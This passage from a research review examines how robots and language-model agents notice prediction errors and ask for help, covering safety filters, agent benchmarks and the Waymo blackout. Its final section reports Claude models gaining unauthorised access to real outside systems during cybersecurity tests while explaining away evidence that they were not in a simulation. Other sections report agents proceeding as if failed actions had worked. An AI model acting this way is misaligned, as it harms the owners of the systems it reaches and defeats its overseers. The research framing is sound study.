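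With a third method, LazyDAgger, the robot asked for even more help than with ConformalDAgger. Under LazyDAgger, the robot asks for help when a classifier predicts a mistake, and gets control back only when its prediction is close to the expert's actual action. So LazyDAgger also uses observed errors, but to decide when to stop asking. The robot learned the new goal with fewer interventions under ConformalDAgger than under LazyDAgger.

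Zhao and colleagues then had a person teach a real robot arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. The operator demonstrated a straight stroke 50 times and later switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch, while EnsembleDAgger asked for only slightly more. In one run shown in the paper, the robot started asking about halfway through, once the zigzags had made its boxes large enough. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot also made a more distinct zigzag than the EnsembleDAgger robot.

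ConformalDAgger had little or no advantage in two other simulated tests. When the expert kept the same goal, all the methods asked for little help and learned about equally well. This is a good result for ConformalDAgger, because a robot that responds to errors should not ask for more help when nothing has changed. When Zhao and colleagues changed the robot's starting position, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger again performed about equally well.

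ConformalDAgger's success is therefore evidence about errors in predicting a person. The expert's idea of the task changed, while the cup and the sponge behaved as before. The test with a new starting position came closest to a change in the physical world, but the robot's actions still had the same effects.

### A safety filter that measures prediction errors

*When World Models Lie* (2026) is the most direct test of errors about the physical world. It studies a safety filter, which is software that checks each action a robot proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. The filter compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A world model predicts the next latent state, *ẑ*_t, and the filter compares it with the state *z*_t that it infers from the next image. The prediction error is the distance between them:

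*e*_t = ‖*z*_t − *ẑ*_t‖.

Adaptive conformal inference turns the record of these errors into a radius *q*, which grows after a miss. The filter also has a learned safety value, *V*(*z*), which estimates how close the robot will come to failure from state *z* if it does its best to avoid it. An ordinary filter looks up the value of the predicted next state. The adaptive filter uses the lowest value within the radius:

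*V̄* = min *V*(*z*), over all *z* with ‖*z* − *ẑ*_{t+1}‖ ≤ min(*q*_{t+1}, *q*_max).

If this pessimistic value is at or below a threshold, a separate policy trained for safety takes control.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.5. After accurate predictions, the radius might be so small that the lowest value within it is 0.4, and the robot continues. After several errors, the radius might grow to include a state with a value of 0.1, and the safe policy takes over, even though the predicted state still has a value of 0.5. In open space, the same errors might change nothing, because no dangerous state lies within the radius. The filter therefore responds mainly to prediction errors that could put the robot in danger, much as PLANEX1 checked only the facts that later steps depended on.

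The cap, *q*_max, stops the filter from considering states so distant that they make no physical sense. It also weakens the guarantee, because ACI relies on sets that can grow without limit. With the settings for the real robot, the theorem gives at least a 75% chance that no more than 62% of the errors in a 100-step run will exceed the radius. Even this assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true after a shift, so the main evidence for the filter comes from the experiments.

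The experiments compare it with two filters that rely on other warning signs. One, UNISafe, comes from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) and uses an ensemble of models trained on the same data to predict the next latent state. UNISafe measures how much their predictions differ, after subtracting the random variation that each model predicts. It treats a state as unsafe if this disagreement exceeds a cut-off, which Seo and colleagues set from familiar runs before deployment.

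*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a method called ACoFi. It estimates the safety of an action beforehand and again one step later, and becomes more cautious if the second estimate is worse. This checks whether the safety estimates are consistent over time, but both depend on the same learned function.

In the first experiment, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. Its world model had learned from 1,500 runs at normal speed, but the test included a slippery region that made the car go 50% faster. The disagreement among UNISafe's models was no higher inside the slippery region than outside it, and it stayed below the cut-off until the car crashed. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because, by its second estimates, the car was getting safer. The distance between predicted and observed states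 rose sharply as the car entered the region, and the adaptive filter steered the car away in time. This was a single illustrated run, so it doesn't show how often the warning signs fail.

In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When nothing had changed, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other filters'. The experimenters then altered the time step of the world model or delayed its images. The adaptive filter still had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi, but it left more tasks unfinished because the main policy had not been trained to resume after the safe policy pulled the arm back from the vase. UNISafe had even fewer failures after these changes, but it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar.

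In the third experiment, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. For each of three conditions, the arm replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each of four filters, making 480 runs in total. The experimenters counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved. All the filters prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the recording contained a sudden, forceful throw, the adaptive filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but ACoFi prevented few. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters.

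These results support the idea that a robot should do less on its own after errors about the world. They are not evidence about asking for help, because the robot switches to its safe policy and never consults a person. Asking for help could not simply replace that policy in this task, because the robot makes 15 decisions a second and the tomato would fall before anyone could answer. A person might be more useful afterwards, when the robot has stopped safely but cannot resume the task. The paper does not test using the safe policy first and then asking for help.

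### What each warning sign misses

Observed error did best in these experiments, but the three warning signs have different blind spots.

| Warning sign | Problems it caught | Problems it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Forceful throws | The slippery region and many failures with delayed images |
| Value consistency | Some random changes in speed and steering | The slippery region, most forceful throws and many failures with delayed images |
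| Observed error | The slippery region, and many failures with forceful throws and delayed images | Any failure that comes before the first visible error |

Ensemble disagreement can warn a robot before it acts, because an unusual action alone may make the models disagree. UNISafe probably detected the forceful throws this way. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake. The car in the slippery region looked normal, so all the models made the same wrong prediction.

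*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about relying on disagreement between models. In four simulated movement tasks, world models predicted 50 steps ahead without any new observations. When the starting state was unfamiliar, an ensemble of five models disagreed strongly at first. The disagreement soon fell to the level seen with familiar starts, even though the predicted body positions were getting further from the truth. The predictions had drifted towards states that were common in training, where the models agreed. A robot that plans far ahead could therefore mistake this agreement for a sign that its plan is sound. When new observations updated the world model at every step, the errors from unfamiliar starts shrank.

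Some evidence supports value consistency. Huriot and colleagues randomly disturbed a simulated car's speed and steering. In runs of about 600 steps, ACoFi averaged 2.4 unsafe steps, compared with 3.4 for a filter with a fixed threshold. In a harder driving task, the number fell from 140 in 1,000 steps to between 20 and 54, depending on the target miss rate. But the learned safety function determined which steps counted as unsafe, and it may be wrong. The random disturbances also made the car sometimes faster and sometimes slower than expected, whereas the slippery region always made it faster. ACoFi may cope better with the first kind of change.

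Observed error is less likely to mislead because it comes from a new observation, but it gives no warning before a first error that is fatal. It also covers only what the latent state represents, so a robot could have the same blind spot as Trinh and colleagues' coin-seeking agent. Delayed images produce large errors even though the world is behaving normally. Caution is sensible whether the world or the images caused the error, but a person asked for help would need to know whether to check the floor or the camera.

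A robot could use disagreement to catch unfamiliar actions before it takes them, and observed error to catch actions that looked familiar but turned out badly. It could also use the error to correct its predictions. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several systems that compare predicted with observed changes as the robot works. One of them corrects its predictor with each new observation before continuing.

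### Asking real people

None of the safety filters needs to account for whether a person would be useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studied this question with 20 participants who supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored. Each participant did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts whenever progress stalled, and one with alerts from a learned policy. Participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch the robot all the time.

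The rule for stalled progress is a simple way of asking for help after errors. It sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy based its alerts on the robot's recent movements, its progress and a local map. Jiang and colleagues trained it on simulated missions, rewarding progress and alerts that led to useful help. They also trained it to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

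| | No alerts | Alerts for stalled progress | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts that led to useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The simple rule increased the explored area by about 5%, and the learned policy increased it by 19% with fewer interruptions. The learned policy sent most of its alerts when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone, and among those cases it favoured the ones where it predicted that help would be useful. This result supports comparing the agent with the helper, as learning to defer does. The learned alerts did not significantly change participants' trust in the robot. The policy stayed fixed during each session, so it did not learn from the person it was working with.

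An agent that knows it has failed may still decide badly whether to ask for help. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) told six open vision-language models, which take both images and text, that a simulated arm had failed. Each model could either act on its own diagnosis or ask a scripted helper, which named the true cause 80% of the time. The penalty was 1 unit for a retry and 1 to 10 units for a question, and a wrong repair added 10. For failed grasps, the two models studied most closely diagnosed the cause correctly about a third of the time, so they should have asked only when the penalty for a question was below about 5.3 units.

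No model properly adjusted how often it asked for help to the penalty for asking. Three asked every time, even when the penalty was 10 units, while another asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was small. The four models with enough data on this point chose the right cause 70% to 81% of the time after asking, but without help they did no better than if they had always guessed the most common cause. When the helper described what had happened in natural language instead of naming one of the listed causes, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%.

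When a grasp failed, the force sensors in the robot's arm were often a better source of information about the cause than a person. A simple classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from the force readings, but no classifier exceeded about 55% from camera images. When Pathak and Krishna gave the models a ten-line summary of the force readings, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause. This supports testing first and asking only if that fails. The models had between 7 and 16 billion parameters, and stronger ones might make better use of both the sensors and the prices.

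### Limits of the designs

Most of these robots had an unusually good helper. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, and ConformalDAgger's simulated expert always knew the best action. The wiping task used a real operator, but the software prompted that person at random to imitate spontaneous interventions. Jiang and colleagues' participants were more realistic, but most were novices and all supervised the same robot. None of the experiments tested a helper whose knowledge was out of date because the world had changed.

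The tasks were also short. A simulated run of 100 steps gives little time for a long-run guarantee to take effect, and ConformalDAgger reset the size of its boxes at the start of every episode. A robot that works in the same building for months would need a rule for how long to remember its errors. The dustpan replays also leave out part of long-term use. The recorded movements could not adapt after the filter stepped in, so the stalling that UNISafe showed in simulation could not appear.

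Researchers set many of the thresholds by hand. Zhao and colleagues chose theirs so that every method would ask few questions before the expert changed goals. This makes the comparison fairer, but a deployed robot would need a threshold before anyone knew what changes to expect. For the simulated arm, the experimenters tuned a single threshold for the safety filters to balance safety against performance.

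Better failure detection might not be enough to make a robot more useful. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated robot tasks from saved points to compare outcomes with and without an intervention. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had any point from which continuing was likely enough to succeed. Allowing a scripted recovery as well raised this to 34. When the only response was to stop and start again, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. One monitor tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5% did worse than never intervening.

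That limit is so strict partly because every failure in the study was a timeout, which wasted time but broke nothing. Many more false alarms could be worthwhile if the robot might otherwise knock over a vase, or if it asked a quick question instead of starting the task again.

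## Experiments with language-model agents that meet surprises

A robot's safety filter can measure prediction error at every step, but most language-model agents have no such measure because their expectations are implicit. Experimenters therefore usually arrange a surprise and study what the agent does next. For the surprise to lead to a request for help, the agent must notice it, then become less confident of finishing the job alone, then change its behaviour, and finally turn to a helper. The migration agent, for example, would have to notice that 7,200 rows is fewer than it expected, become less sure that the copy worked, postpone the deletion, and write to the administrator.

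Losses compound along this chain. If an agent completed each of the four steps 70% of the time, only 24% of surprises would lead to a request for help. Most experiments test one or two of the steps, and the evidence is weakest for the last.

### Noticing the surprise

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs from real software projects), they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday chores through simulated apps, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted the runs in which the file or command appeared in the agent's output, and those in which the agent opened, ran or called it.

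The agents used gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on terminal tasks. Each attempted every task ten times.

| Tasks | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Both columns are shares of all runs. In Terminal-Bench, agents used the file in 46% to 63% of the runs where they found it. In AppWorld, they almost never used the planted solution. With gpt-oss-120b, the help page appeared in 97.5% of runs, but the agent called the command in only 0.5%. The planted solutions raised that model's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

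An agent might also notice a solution but not use it, because it suspects a trap or considers copying it cheating. To test this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning that followed each sighting in runs where the agent never used the solution. GLM-4.7 found no runs in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the file in at least about 97% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of them, but usually moved on without giving a reason.

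This makes deliberate refusal less likely, though a model can have a reason that it does not write down. Two further tests point towards inattention. Renaming the file README.md, a name agents routinely open, left the rate of use at about 37%. The rate rose to 53% when a message asked the agent, just as it found the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The message might have worked partly by giving the agent permission to use what it found, but it did not mention the file.

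Agents also used the solution more often when they reasoned for longer. At its lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 18% of the Terminal-Bench runs where it came across one, compared with 46% at its highest setting. Telling agents to investigate every file also made them use the solution more often, and it raised the success rate on the ordinary version of the benchmark, which has no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them better at fixing bugs but less likely to use a solution they had found.

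Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. In the example runs that models learn from, the result of each command almost always fits the plan, so a model learns to look for the information it expected. They tried three kinds of extra training, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task, but none made the models use planted solutions more often.

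A planted solution is helpful, but an agent can do the job properly without it. Agents might pay more attention to a surprise that signals a problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They froze agents at a decisive moment, altered the agents' latest observation, and asked various models for the next action. In one group of cases, the agent had just clicked to open a chat with a second colleague, but the screen still showed the chat with the first. An agent that misses this will send its message, which in one example concerned a password, to the wrong person.

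Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried on as if its last action had worked in 21% of these cases, GPT-4o in 38%, and two versions of Llama in 56%. Another language model graded the responses. It agreed with human graders only about 76% of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark, so small differences between models mean little. All the models are also at least a year and a half old. Still, the cases were easy in one respect, because nothing on the screen had changed and the agent only had to compare the screen with what it had been trying to do.

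### Whether confidence falls

An agent that notices a surprise should usually become less sure of success. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on SWE-Bench tasks and estimate, after every command, their chance of fixing the bug within the 70-command limit. The researchers expected these estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, because they quickly gained confidence on the ones they would solve. This ability then fell below its starting level as they slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail. Several of them distinguished the two much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on their work after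 submitting it. As with the message about planted solutions, prompting the models to look back led them to use information they had not been using.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kaddour and colleagues, who found that the confidence of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually fell during a task. The models and prompts differed, and an average over a run is a poor measure of how a model reacts to a particular event, because confidence can also rise when the code is nearly finished or fall when time is running out. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate after every command, so their data could show whether confidence drops after a failed test. But they report averages by step number, which mix failed tests with everything else that happened at that step.

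The length of a run can also make a confidence score look more informative than it is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) scored each run by the geometric mean of GPT-5.1's step-by-step confidence. On a set of simulated household tasks, this score predicted failure well, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. But when Matsnev replaced the model's confidence values with random numbers, the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, and the score mostly reflected run length. An agent that asked for help when such a score fell might be asking only because the run had been long.

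### Acting more cautiously

Barkan and colleagues devised a contract game that is the clearest test of how failure changes behaviour. They found 271 short programming tasks that all the original models in the study could solve and 193 that none of them could. They then ran one trial for each of the 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, drawing the tasks at random from the two lists.

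The model wins or loses a dollar on each contract it accepts. With each decision, it states its chance of success, and it can see all the earlier offers, answers and results. At every position in the sequence, exactly half of the 512 trials offer a solvable task. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, while a model that accepted everything would break even.

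Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more by accepting fewer contracts, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed. Neither became much better at judging individual tasks. Caution alone can raise profits. In an invented example, a model ranks 100 contracts by its chance of success, and 50 of them are solvable.

| Contracts the model accepts | Solvable | Unsolvable | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| The 90 it ranks highest | 48 | 42 | $6 |
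| The 50 it ranks highest | 33 | 17 | $16 |
| 50 chosen at random | 25 | 25 | $0 |

The first three rows use the same ranking and therefore have the same AUROC. Only the cut-off changes.

Suppose the model could hand each rejected contract to a helper who always succeeds. When it keeps 90 contracts, it makes ten requests, two of them needless, and misses 42 chances to get useful help. When it keeps 50, it misses only 17 chances but makes 17 needless requests. Asking more often is worthwhile here if failures do more harm than interruptions. The model would need to rank the contracts better to reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

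Sonnet 3.5's stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues explain this by showing that each model behaved almost as if it accepted a contract only when its confidence exceeded a fixed threshold. When gains and losses are equal, a 50% threshold maximises expected profit, but all the models were averse to risk and required higher confidence. If many of a model's estimates lie just above its threshold, a small drop in confidence makes it turn down many contracts. The models therefore seem to use their confidence well when deciding, but every model remained overconfident even after failing half of the tasks.

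The game provides limited evidence of spontaneous caution, because Barkan and colleagues instructed the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful afterwards. Sonnet 3.5 may have been better at following this advice than at learning from experience. They also report the acceptance rate at each position averaged over all possible histories. This shows that the models became more cautious as the game went on, but not that a model was more cautious after four failures than after four successes. The 512 trials contain every possible history, so the design is well suited to that comparison.

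The version of Sonnet 3.5 in the game dates from October 2024, and GPT 4.1 from April 2025. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, came out in late 2025. Newer models did not always learn better, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. But in a separate test without feedback, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, while GPT and Llama models showed no trend. Current models could therefore behave quite differently in the game.

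### Asking for help

An agent that has become less confident still has to recognise that a person could help. It cannot do so from a single confidence score, which may be low either because the next action is difficult or because the request is unclear. Matsnev therefore has the model score both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at every step. The uncertainty score runs from 0 if there is only one correct interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing, and the agent has to ask for clarification if it reaches 0.5.

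Matsnev tested this with five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. Half of the tasks were deliberately vague. For example, a shopping request might leave out the colour, or a household instruction might be to put a mug "somewhere". If the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full instruction and continued.

The table gives the average F1 score across the five models. F1 combines the share of the agent's requests that were about vague tasks with the share of vague tasks on which it asked. A perfect score is 1.

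| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for the action and the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking about every task (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the scores helped a great deal, but from a low starting point, as the last row shows. In the shopping tasks, asking every time would have given a better F1 score. In the household tasks, the separate scores did about as well on F1 as asking every time, with fewer needless requests. Agents using them decided correctly whether to ask in 68% of household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking, but in only 49% of shopping tasks.

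The results also varied widely between models and tasks. GPT-5.1 asked for help on 48% of the vague household tasks but only 10% of the vague shop tasks. In the household tasks, 94% of its requests were justified. The extra questions about uncertainty may have distracted the models slightly. Across all of Matsnev's benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with one uncertainty score and 27.0% with two. In some failed runs, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was vague and little on what to do next.

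The model updates both scores at every step and can see its earlier ones, so its uncertainty about the request could rise after a surprise. The experiment does not show whether this happens, because the vague tasks are vague from the start and the F1 score depends only on whether the agent asked at some point in the run. A question before the first search counts the same as one after three failed searches.

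Some cases in MIRAGE-Bench come closer to testing whether a surprise prompts a request for help. In one, the user tells the agent to sort a list by a column called "Company eye", but the agent reaches the right menu and finds no such column. It can message the user or report that the task is impossible, but GPT-4o selected the "Company" column and carried on. Zhang and colleagues gave full marks for recognising and reporting this kind of problem, half marks for continuing to search, and none for pretending the task was possible. The average marks imply that GPT-4o reported the problem in about 8% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 13%.

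These figures are low partly because the test covers a single step, and an agent that kept searching might have told the user later. The test also has no matching cases in which the column exists, so we can't tell from it how much the surprise increased the chance of a report. In the cases with an unchanged screen, Zhang and colleagues counted handing the job back to the user without a retry as a failure. That is reasonable after a click that did nothing, but it means some requests for help counted against the agent.

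These experiments therefore don't test the last link, whether a model's own failed prediction makes it ask for help more often. The tests of SOS don't either, because the models decided whether to ask after a first answer without learning whether it was wrong. To test this link, an experiment would need to give the same model the same task with and without a failed prediction, and make a helper available in both cases.

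### Repairing the error without help

An agent that notices a surprise may not need a helper. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied how people and models recover from mistakes in ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played, and compared them with public records of language-model agents playing the same 25 games. Many of the agents had a harness, software around the model that helps it remember, test its ideas and plan.

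| | People | Models with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs studied | 144 | 119 |
| Wrong conclusions about the rules | 15 | 593 |
| Later corrected | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal | 1,002 | 822 |
| Later recovered | 916 (91%) | 728 (89%) |

The 40-fold difference probably overstates how often the models misunderstood the games compared with people. The models' mistakes were easier to find because they wrote their beliefs down in notes and code, whereas people said only some of what they were thinking. The more useful result is that the models corrected about three-quarters of their wrong conclusions without outside help. They also did some of the checking that Engländer and colleagues found lacking in older models. About 5% of the models' information-gathering actions served only to investigate an unexpected result, and another 36% combined several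 purposes.

All these runs succeeded, which makes recovery look more common than it is. Suppose that 100 runs each contain one error and that the agent corrects half of them. If 80% of the corrected runs and 20% of the others succeed, 40 of the 50 successful runs will contain a correction. Someone who looked only at the successes would put the recovery rate at 80% instead of 50%. The table also leaves out the models that played without a harness, which finished far fewer games. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied resolved 52% of their errors, and that may be a better guide to ordinary work, although the tasks and models were different.

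Even a much lower rate would support trying a correction before asking for help when mistakes do little harm. In the worked example with a changed world, testing a correction first was worthwhile after two errors if it worked about a quarter of the time. A wrong move in a game usually wastes only a few turns, and the player can restart the level. The data don't cover mistakes that the agent cannot reverse. Success also does not prove understanding, since 142 of the wrong conclusions in the winning runs had no recorded correction.

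An agent also has to remember what it has learned from a surprise. Liu and colleagues found that when GPT-6 Astra played with only its own notes as memory, it later abandoned 55 of the 221 main rules it had correctly identified. With software that preserved more of its reasoning, it abandoned 4 of 132. The two sets of records differ in how much reasoning they show, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But an agent that forgets its last three errors cannot treat them as a cluster and may repeat a repair that has already failed.

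Li's PreAct replays stored programs and automatically returns control to the full agent when a screen check fails. Because software does the checking, the agent does not first have to notice the mismatch or lose confidence, two early steps that are unreliable. This works only for expectations that someone has written down.

A program can pass all its checks without completing its task. For example, the program for adding a phone contact checks that the first name was entered only by looking for the last-name field, and it finishes without looking for the new contact. One version filled in the form, pressed "Save" and passed every check, but no contact appeared. Li found five programs that failed in this way. PreAct therefore reruns each new program from a clean start and stores it only if a separate evaluator confirms that the task is done. With this safeguard, agents solved an average of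 1.2 more of 15 phone tasks on their second attempt than on their first. Without it, they solved 1.4 fewer.

The migration agent would similarly need to check the final result of a repair, for instance by comparing the customers in the two databases, as well as confirming that each command ran. It also has to consider whether it can safely repeat the work. Li warns against running a program twice when it takes actions such as sending a message or charging a card. Copying the customer table again is probably harmless, but if the migration script also emails every customer, the agent should ask before running it again.

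## Help requests and missed surprises in deployed systems

In most of these experiments, one agent meets one surprise and a helper answers at once. If a company runs hundreds of agents, they may all meet the same surprise within an hour, with only a few people to help. Other agents work for hours with nobody to ask. In recorded cases from real use, robotaxis asked for more help than anyone could give, and language-model agents carried on when they should have stopped.

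### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation rose sharply, a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

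The cars coped well at first. A Waymo product director, Chinmay Jain, later told city supervisors that they had difficulty as the blackout lasted into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco reported that by then more and more cars were requesting remote checks. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and at least one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

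Waymo paused the service that evening. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have done so as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

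Koopman's advice amounts to making a whole fleet more cautious after errors. Each car detected only a dark traffic signal, which it could usually handle alone. The company could see help requests coming from across the city at far above the normal rate, which was much stronger evidence that the situation had changed.

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars ask for confirmation less often. It explained that the requests were a precaution from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars would expect dark signals. Asking less is sensible if remote workers nearly always confirmed the cars' plans. But Waymo does not say how many requests the cars made or how often an answer changed a car's decision, so outsiders cannot tell how many requests were unnecessary. The outage information also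 helps only with power cuts, not with the other surprises an earthquake would bring.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo reported that it had since adjusted its driving software further, given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most important problems first. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Jain also said Waymo could increase the supply of remote assistance. But SFCTA records that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars or say when it would expand its capacity. The city therefore has little basis for judging whether a similar surge would overwhelm the service again.

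### How a shared surprise creates a queue

A backlog of help requests can form quickly. In an invented example, 500 cars each ask for help 0.2 times an hour, and three operators each answer 60 requests an hour. The operators normally receive 100 requests an hour and could answer 180, so they are busy 56% of the time. A blackout then raises requests tenfold, to 1,000 an hour. The queue grows by 820 an hour, reaching 410 after half an hour. A new request will then wait 410/180 hours, or about two hours and 17 minutes. Even if the power comes back at that moment and requests return to their normal rate, the backlog will shrink by only 80 an hour and last about five more hours.

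This calculation assumes new requests keep arriving at the same rate. If a waiting car makes no further requests, the queue reaches about 260 cars after half an hour and eventually levels off with 410 of the 500 cars standing still. The other 90 then request help as fast as the operators can answer.

Under the expected-cost rule, delay counts against asking for help, so a request becomes less worthwhile as the queue grows. If a car's calculation is based on getting an answer within seconds, the car will keep asking when the real wait is two hours. Each extra request also adds 20 seconds to the wait of every request behind it, which the calculation omits if it covers only the car's own journey.

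The table compares some ways to shorten the queue, using the simpler calculation.

| Change | Questions per hour | Answers per hour | Waiting after half an hour | Wait for a new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 180 | 410 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Twice as many operators | 1,000 | 360 | 320 | 53 minutes |
| One answer for every four cars | 250 | 180 | 35 | 12 minutes |
| Requests only double, because cars know about the blackout | 200 | 180 | 10 | 3 minutes |

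To keep up with all 1,000 requests, the company would need 17 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Answering one question for many cars is much cheaper, and Waymo's outage information works in a similar way. This suits questions with the same answer for every car, such as whether the power is out in a district, but not questions about whether a particular junction is clear. A shared answer also spreads any mistake to every car that receives it.

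Ranking requests can prevent some of the worst harm, even though it does not shorten the queue. If 20 of the 410 waiting cars are blocking emergency vehicles, operators who take those first can deal with all 20 in about seven minutes. The order also matters when cars block one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free certain cars before the rest could move. This is difficult if the software treats each car separately. Smith also suspects that driverless-car companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they receive more than they can handle, which could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

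Driverless cars also need a safe way to wait for help. Engineering standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as such a state. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as less automated than Waymo's cars are supposed to be. Smith also notes that a blackout could cut off wireless communication, leaving requests for help unanswered. A car that can pull over and park does far less harm than one stopped in a lane, however long it waits.

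This problem affects software agents less when each one asks its own user, because the requests that follow a shared surprise then go to many different people. But if one administrator supervises 50 agents that are migrating databases, and a cloud provider changes how its databases count rows, all 50 agents may ask about missing rows at once. The administrator could answer them all with one message if the agents group their questions and leave the old databases alone while they wait.

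### Agents that explained the evidence away

In 2026, several Claude models failed in the opposite way. They gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Signs that they were on the real internet were therefore prediction errors. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied how the models had interpreted these signs.

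Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, could recognise signs that the system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each command output from the run, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, treated the output as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in 27%.

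The agents that Engländer and colleagues studied mostly passed over planted solutions without comment. Mythos 5 often did comment on the evidence but explained it away. An agent that believes it is in an "elaborate simulation" can fit nearly any observation to that belief, because such a simulation could contain almost anything. If the agent asks for help only when something surprises it, it will then not ask.

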